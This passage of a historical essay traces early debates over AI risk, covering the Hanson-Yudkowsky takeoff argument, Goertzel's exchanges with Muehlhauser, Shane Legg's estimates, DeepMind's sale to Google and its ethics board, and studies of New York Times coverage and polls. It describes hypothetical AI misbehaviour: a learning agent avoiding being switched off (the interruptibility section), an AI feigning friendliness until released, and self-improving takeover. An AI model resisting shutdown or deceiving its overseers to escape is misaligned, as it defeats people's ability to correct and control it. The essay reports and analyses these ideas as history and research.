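Goertzel's plan also requires enough time for people to learn from the first human-level machines before anything much more powerful is built. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this at the end of 2008 in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared.

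Hanson thought change could be fast. He had noted that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry. He thought that if machine intelligence brought a similar jump, the economy might double every week to every month. But he expected the growth to be spread across the whole economy, as earlier growth had been, because firms sell and license their improvements and copy one another's.

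Yudkowsky expected a rapid rise in machine intelligence to happen in one place. People have improved their tools, farms and institutions for thousands of years, he argued, but always with the same kind of brain. An AI that improved its own program would also improve its ability to make further improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. While each fission caused slightly less than one further fission on average, the reaction died away. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small improvement in an AI could similarly take it past a threshold, after which its intelligence would grow without further help from people.

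Hanson thought this required too much. By his estimate, an AI that went from unimportant to able to take over the world in a week would need its abilities to double about 60 times, or about once every three hours. He thought a mathematical model could produce such growth if it included two things that speed each other up and left out everything that slows them down. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s so that it could use better tools to make still better ones. The laboratory was very influential but did not advance far beyond the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not improved the brains of the people using them, so the feedback loop was incomplete.

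They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it depended mostly on a large stock of knowledge, which takes time to gather and can be shared by many groups. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into the design of minds mattered more, and pointed out that fairly small changes to an ape's brain had let humans dominate the planet.

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as support for his view, because a fairly simple design had surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task and that most valuable work requires much more knowledge.

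The language models that followed learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and several companies built similar ones within months of each other, much as Hanson would have expected. But they mostly use one general method of learning, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Neither result shows what would happen once AI systems did most of the work of improving themselves.

Hanson has stayed sceptical. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought that people who think seriously about the future gave far too much of their attention to AI risk, and that the current boom looked no different from earlier ones. His view of the boom has held up poorly, since the earlier booms ended in slumps and this one has produced systems far more general than any before it.

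### "No clear, formal argument"

In the first half of 2012, Goertzel debated the Scary Idea by correspondence with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel complained that when he asked people at the institute for their argument, they told him to read Yudkowsky's blog posts until he found it. He asked the institute to give up the idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was only an intuition. He added that he would stop his work if anyone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

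Muehlhauser said the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He wished that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written something like Chalmers's article ten years earlier. He planned to write up the arguments himself and defend whatever he still believed afterward. His concession supports Goertzel's complaint about the institute's way of arguing, though it does not make the idea false.

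The two then argued about whether a very intelligent machine could have a very stupid goal. Goertzel's example was turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He doubted that a superintelligence would keep such a goal, which seemed to him "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by human standards. A machine with that goal, like the car-painting AI, would have no reason to drop it.

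In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel debated a paper in which Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom gave the example of a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi. Goertzel replied that what is possible in principle does not matter much. He thought that intelligence and goals affect each other in practice, and that a machine built to calculate pi would probably end up doing something less idiotic.

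Goertzel's distinction between what is possible and what is likely matters because an argument about all possible minds cannot show which ones developers will build. But he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his own view either. Even if he was right that machines drift away from silly goals, they might drift towards others that people would like no better.

Goertzel observed that both he and the institute had intuitions much stronger than their arguments. The institute felt that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone but could show only that it plausibly might. He felt sure that OpenCog would turn out kind if people raised it properly, but could show only that this was plausible. He added that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an extremely strong argument or widespread hysteria.

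Goertzel was right about how society usually treats new projects, but his rule is a poor one for a project that might kill people who never agreed to it. Under the rule, the machine gets built even if the intuition that it is safe is as uncertain as the intuition that it is dangerous. Governments do not apply this rule to new medicines, whose makers must produce evidence of safety before selling them.

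### What became of the challenge

Other AI developers still make Goertzel's complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, wrote that critics accused them of working to destroy the world, but that there was "no standard argument to respond to". They thought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came closest to providing one, but they did not think it proved its case.

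Goertzel also read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and kept working on general AI. He wrote that his response to the book reached largely the same conclusion as his 2010 essay. He does seem to have changed his mind about Bostrom's position. In 2010 he listed Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil among the well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea. By 2025 he was calling *Superintelligence* an "anti-AGI work" and saying that Yudkowsky had already aired every idea in it.

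He cited language models as new evidence that values and intelligence are connected in practice, since developers can influence the models' behaviour through training. Language models do give some support to his old plan, because researchers have learned a great deal about AI behaviour from systems that are not yet very dangerous. But developers can train a model to behave in different ways, which suggests that its intelligence does not determine its values. He also argued that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, but mammals' compassion may have come from evolving to care for their young and not from their intelligence.

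Goertzel's current project is Hyperon. He does not expect language models alone to lead to AGI. He wants thousands or millions of people to develop and govern AGI together, because he thinks a system with so many contributors is less likely to have narrow and destructive goals. In 2010 he called provably safe AGI infeasible, and in May 2024 he went further, describing the concept as potentially very dangerous.

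### Legg's estimate

Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel and knew the institute's arguments too. His 2008 doctoral thesis was titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, and he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, he answered Alexander Kruel's questions about AI risk. According to AI Impacts, most of the experts Kruel interviewed seem to have found extinction implausible.

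Legg gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said it depended on the definition. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. He ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

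He was less sure about a hard takeoff. He expected the people who had built a human-level AGI to make it much more intelligent, after which it would probably start to improve itself. This self-improvement might be very fast, or it might prove impossible because extra computing power brought smaller and smaller gains.

Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken and egg problem, because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and so they couldn't say how to make one safe. He said some theoretical questions were worth studying, but without a concrete understanding of AGI the analysis would be "very shaky". Shortly before founding DeepMind, he had proposed an organisation that would back several promising AGI teams and develop general ideas about safety in the background.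 Once a team made serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

One reader of the interview objected that understanding AGI is not the same as building it, and that researchers could study a range of possible designs and check that they were safe before trying them out. The later history of AI mostly supports Legg's view, since researchers discovered many abilities and faults of neural networks only by training them. But his plan leaves the hardest safety work until the system is nearly ready, when the builders know most about it but also have the least time and the most to gain by finishing.

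Legg's answers also show that his company was working directly towards the thing he feared. Kruel asked what milestone would suggest that human-level AI was less than five years away. Legg said that when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw, and apply what it had learned in one game to another, "we'll be getting close". In 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned seven Atari video games from the images on the screen. The program learned each game separately, so it did not meet Legg's condition of carrying learning between games, but DeepMind was plainly trying to reach his milestone.

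Legg told TIME that he often talked explicitly about how soon AGI might come and what risks it posed, to see how people reacted, because many found the topic "completely bonkers".

### From the Summit to Google

The founders went to America to look for money. *Book Review*, a Substack post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says that Legg brought them to the Singularity Summit and introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced the two men to Peter Thiel. The *New York Times* later put Thiel's investment in DeepMind at £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time), nine times what the institute's staff said he had given them over about the same period. Jaan Tallinn, another donor to the institute, invested in DeepMind in later rounds, and his fund ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

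Yudkowsky had therefore helped DeepMind, the leading AGI company of its time, find its first important investor. The Summit had drawn attention to the dangers of AGI and also connected people who wanted to build it with people who could fund it.

According to LessWrong's *Book review* of the same history, in late 2012 Thiel declined to invest further in DeepMind because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

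### The terms of the sale

The founders asked Google for conditions, and the technology news site The Information reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. In 2015 Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that the board was part of the agreement, and that Google had also accepted a ban on using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* described another document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to the magazine's unnamed source, it gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever the company created it.

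These terms arguably pass the most demanding of the four tests of whether the concern was taken seriously, which is whether it changed practice. The founders used their bargaining power to obtain binding rules, one of which dealt specifically with AGI. Neither the institute nor Goertzel had obtained anything like it. But the parties kept the text of the terms and the names of the board's members secret, so outsiders could not tell what the board could stop.

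The board accomplished little. It met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and later accounts describe no second meeting. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure that would make the company more independent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a group made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

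The fate of the military clause is less clear. In 2018 Google published principles for all its AI work that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. In 2024 *TIME* reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Google removed the promise about weapons in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google's principles were separate from the terms of the sale, and the company has not said whether it still considers the 2014 clause binding, but the clause can offer little protection if the founder who negotiated it now defends the opposite policy.

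DeepMind's safety research has outlasted the board. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, about machines that learn from rewards. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person switches it off and takes it inside. The robot loses rewards each time, so it learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted it to. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to change the learning rule so that interruptions do not affect what the robot learns to prefer.

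This is a small version of the car-painting AI problem, and researchers at a leading AI company helped produce a mathematical solution to it. The solution deals with what a machine learns from past interruptions. It does not stop a machine that can plan ahead from realizing that somebody may switch it off and acting to prevent that.

### Why both kept building

A developer's estimate of the risk from general AI was evidently a poor guide to whether the developer would stop building it. Goertzel would not put a number on the danger, and Legg thought extinction might be as likely as not, but their plans were nearly the same. Both wanted to build early systems, learn how they worked and use that knowledge to make later ones safe.

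As a precaution, Legg and his partners negotiated for a board with the power to control an AGI, while Goertzel relied on openness and large numbers of contributors. Each approach has a weakness that the other avoids. Anyone can copy open code, including the nasty people Goertzel worried about, and a board inside a company is effective only if the company is willing to obey it.

Both also assumed that the work would go on without them. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he did with his career. If that is true, a careful developer who gives up leaves the work to careless ones. But every developer who distrusts the others can reason the same way, and each one who acts on it adds another competitor. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to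 do it first. Musk hosted DeepMind's ethics board that August, and in December he and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI.

Legg had seen this danger in 2011, when he told Kruel that too few people were aware of the risks. But he thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race. At a Stanford event in 2026, Hassabis called the environment AGI was arriving in the "most ferocious" in history. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted regulation that could keep up with them.

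## Artificial intelligence in the New York Times, 1986 to 2016

Unlike Goertzel and Legg, who had argued with members of the Singularity Institute in person, most people learned about AI from news and films. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Stanford researcher Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel, measured thirty years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. They found that the coverage was mostly optimistic and that the fear of losing control of AI was rare but growing.

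### How they measured it

Fast and Horvitz searched every article the newspaper published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than 3 million, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found more than 8,000. They chose paragraphs because a single sentence often leaves out what "it" refers to, while somebody reading a whole article may miss the relevant passage.

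Three people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, then read each paragraph separately for 15 cents each. They rated how closely the paragraph related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, both on five-point scales. They also marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns they found in it, and could mark several or none.

Fast and Horvitz discarded paragraphs with little connection to AI and grouped the rest by article. They measured coverage as a share of everything the newspaper published that year, and each hope or concern as a share of that year's AI articles. Because the newspaper was writing more about AI, a concern could appear in many more articles without its share rising.

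The same pool of workers judged old and new articles at about the same time. If they found more worry in the articles from 2015 than in those from 1987, that is not because readers had become easier to alarm in between.

### More coverage, most of it favourable

Coverage fell when the field's second slump began in 1987, reached its lowest level in 1995, and began to rise steeply in late 2009. The share of articles that discussed AI more than quadrupled from 2009 to 2016, according to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a post about the study.

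Fast and Horvitz did not know what caused the rise. They noted that it followed new successes with neural networks and the front-page story about the panel's meeting at Asilomar. The rise came more than eight years after *Wired*'s 2001 story on friendly AI, and about three years before the usual date for the start of the deep learning boom.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But an article counted as optimistic if its average rating was even slightly above the midpoint, as when the three raters gave its only relevant paragraph 3, 3 and 4. The raters agreed 70 percent of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic, compared with 97 percent of the time on whether a paragraph had anything to do with AI.

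Much of the optimism probably concerned ordinary products rather than the singularity. Fast and Horvitz listed the subject keywords most strongly associated with AI articles in each period, including space weapons in the late 1980s, chess in the late 1990s, vacuum cleaners in the early 2000s and search engines after that. A 2006 article described a search engine with "a heavy dose of artificial intelligence" that could find results Google might miss.

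Longevity and nanotechnology appear among the keywords for 2000 to 2004, when Joy and Kurzweil were arguing about both, and "doomsday" appears for 2010 to 2015. This is weak evidence, because a keyword needed to apply to only two AI articles to make the list.

For the years before 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of articles. They found 247 that mentioned robots and 40 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977. The robots of the 1950s were mostly guided missiles, and those of the 1960s and 1970s were mostly spacecraft. Concern that AI would take people's jobs first appeared in the early 1980s. Reporters in Wiener's day wrote about "electronic brains" and "machines that think", which a search for "AI" and "robot" would miss, so these results do not mean that the newspaper ignored him.

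### 231 mentions in thirty years

The labels show which hopes and fears became more common.

| Label | What the raters looked for | Change in its share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People lose control of powerful AI systems | More than tripled from the 1980s |
| Absence of ethics | AI does harm because it cannot reason about ethics | Rose |
| Work, negative | AI takes people's jobs | Rose sharply in recent years |
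| Lack of progress | AI advances more slowly than expected | Highest in 1988, then fell |
| Work, positive | AI makes work easier or unnecessary | Fell |
| Healthcare | AI helps with diagnosis, new drugs or care | Rose |
| Merging, positive | People merge with AI in a good way, for example through robotic limbs | Rose |

Concern about loss of control more than tripled, but from a very low base. Raters marked it only 231 times in thirty years. Even if each mention came from a different article, that is about one article in 13,000. Someone who read every article would have come across it about once every seven weeks on average, and much less often in the early years.

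In the late 1980s, when concern about AI's progress peaked in the coverage, the complaint was that AI did too little, so few readers would have worried about controlling it. A 1988 article described an industry that was cutting back because it had failed to build machines that could "recognize objects or reason like a human".

The hope of merging with machines, which Kurzweil had promoted, grew along with the fear of losing control. The study does not show whether the same articles expressed both. The label for merging is broad, covering artificial limbs for disabled people as well as transhumanism. Fast and Horvitz used separate labels for a good and a bad singularity but did not comment on how either changed.

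### How reliable the labels are

Three raters assessed each paragraph, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of them had to mark a concern before it counted. They tested this on military uses of AI by reading every paragraph that at least one rater had marked for that concern and judging for themselves whether it expressed it.

When Fast and Horvitz required only one of the three raters' votes, 81 percent of the marked paragraphs were correct. Requiring two votes removed all the mistakes but also lost 41 percent of the genuine examples. Requiring all three kept only 18 percent of the genuine examples. Because many of the concerns were already rare, they settled on one vote and accepted some mistakes.

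If the raters were equally accurate about loss of control, and the 231 mentions follow the one-vote rule, about 190 of them really expressed the fear, but only about 110 did so clearly enough for two of the three raters to notice. The raters may have been less accurate here, since a loss of control is harder to recognise than a killer drone. Nobody checked the paragraphs that all three raters left unmarked, so the number of missed mentions is unknown.

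These mistakes do not necessarily exaggerate the increase. If the rate of error is constant, they make the concern's proportional growth look smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters wrongly marked 1 percent of AI articles every year, while the share that really expressed the fear rose from 1 percent to 6 percent. The real share would have grown sixfold, but the measured share would have grown only three and a half times, from 2 percent to 7 percent. The small number of articles is a bigger problem, because a few more or fewer could noticeably change the share in a year with little coverage of AI.

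### What counted as loss of control

The label also covers much more than the argument about friendly AI. Fast and Horvitz illustrated it with two examples from films, Skynet from the *Terminator* series and *Ex Machina*, in which a robot manipulates a man into letting it out of the building where its maker keeps it.

The first example is the rebellion that Yudkowsky had spent years telling people not to imagine. The second is fairly close to Kurzweil's warning at the 2009 Summit that an AI might pretend to be friendly until people released it. A film review that mentioned Skynet could receive the same label as a careful account of Omohundro's argument. The AAAI panel's report had used films to explain the fear. Using them to define the label made it harder to find out whether newspapers had reported other reasons for that fear.

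Some articles closer to the friendly AI debate may have received other labels. Fast and Horvitz illustrated the concern about ethics with a 2015 article on why Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were worried about AI. It said machines were starting to make decisions like people but "don't have morality and likely never will". This at least raises the question of a machine's values, but it suggests that nobody could give a machine any, a view Yudkowsky had disputed since 2001.

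An article could also count without endorsing the fear. The study's own example of loss of control is the opening of the newspaper's story about the AAAI panel, and most of the panel's members were sceptical of that outcome. The label therefore measures whether the newspaper reported the concern, which is the lowest of the four tests for taking a concern seriously. It does not show whether the articles gave reasons for or against the fear.

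### A second newspaper

In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) studied coverage of AI in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020. They used a program to sort 10,089 articles by topic, then read every tenth article and identified ten ways of presenting the technology. The most hopeful was "Gate to heaven", in which AI might free people from work altogether, and the darkest was "Frankenstein monster".

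They agreed with Fast and Horvitz that the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic overall, and "Helping hand", which presents AI as a useful tool, was among the most common frames. But they described the coverage from 1985 to the end of the 1990s as more dystopian and said it became more hopeful afterwards, whereas Fast and Horvitz had found more optimism than pessimism throughout.

Part of the difference probably comes from what each group counted. Cools and colleagues included articles about automation, many of which dealt with job losses. They also counted an article as dystopian if it described a machine's shortcomings. One of their examples is a 1989 report that translation programs often produced incomprehensible results because they could translate words but not meaning. That report is negative about AI because the programs worked poorly, not because AI might become too powerful.

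Their two frames for losing control do not isolate the concern about friendly AI either. "Kasparov syndrome" covers machines that threaten to overrule people, and "Frankenstein monster" covers machines that already have. But Cools and colleagues illustrate both with machines that take people's jobs. A worker replaced by a machine has lost control of something important, but the machine's owner may still control the machine.

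### Reddit and fiction

Fast and Horvitz also looked at Reddit, a large online discussion site, because one newspaper does not represent the whole public. They trained a program on their raters' labels to recognise paragraphs about loss of control, and ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The program classified about 80 percent of a sample of 100 posts correctly. Concern about loss of control followed much the same trend on Reddit as in the newspaper.

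This supports the finding for those years but does not cover the 1980s and 1990s. The program also learned the raters' broad idea of loss of control, so agreement between the two sources does not make the label more precise. Reddit users may have been discussing the same news stories, so the two trends may not be independent.

Fiction connects hopes and fears about AI more closely than the newspaper labels do. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* sorted the ideas in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into pairs of a hope and a matching fear. For example, the hope of a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope of a life without work goes with the fear of becoming useless. The idea of control links the hope and fear in each pair. The Singularity Summits had a similar mixture of hope and worry, but writers could have written these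 stories without having heard of friendly AI.

### What the public thought

Early pollsters asked mostly about jobs. A 1965 Harris poll found that only 8 percent of Americans felt threatened by automation at work, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. GovAI's *Trend across time* reports that the US National Science Foundation ran eight surveys between 1983 and 2003 that asked whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. Neither question measured whether people worried about controlling intelligent machines.

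*A survey of attitudes toward computers* came a little closer to the concern that machines could escape human control. A 1970 North American study had found that people saw computers either as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines". About a decade later, Australians expressed unease about the control computers could exercise over their lives, though they may have been thinking of the computers at their bank or tax office.

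The best evidence from before 2012 comes from a 1987 poll by Cambridge Reports. It asked Americans whether computers with artificial intelligence, if scientists really could develop them, would do society more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of both. The Monmouth University Poll asked the same question in 2015 and 2023.

| Year | More harm than good | About equal | More good than harm |
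|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 39% | 29% | 20% |
| 2015 | 42% | 43% | 11% |
| 2023 | 41% | 46% | 9% |

In the 1987 poll, pessimists outnumbered optimists by about two to one, while in the *New York Times* optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by at least as much. The two results are compatible because the poll asked about machines that did not yet exist, while the newspaper wrote mostly about existing ones. Someone who dreaded a thinking machine could still welcome a program that recognised speech.

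The share of people expecting more harm than good hardly changed between 1987 and 2015, even though by 2015 the newspaper wrote far more about AI and mentioned loss of control more often. The share expecting more good than harm fell, mainly because more people expected equal amounts of both.

In 2015, 44 percent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. There is no earlier figure to compare this with. Among people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 44 percent were worried, compared with 47 percent of those who had heard nothing, so the news was probably not the main source of the fear. Worry varied more by education. It was 54 percent among people with no more than a high school education and 28 percent among college graduates.

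By 2023 the share worried about AI's risk to human existence had risen to 55 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use and only 9 percent were more excited.
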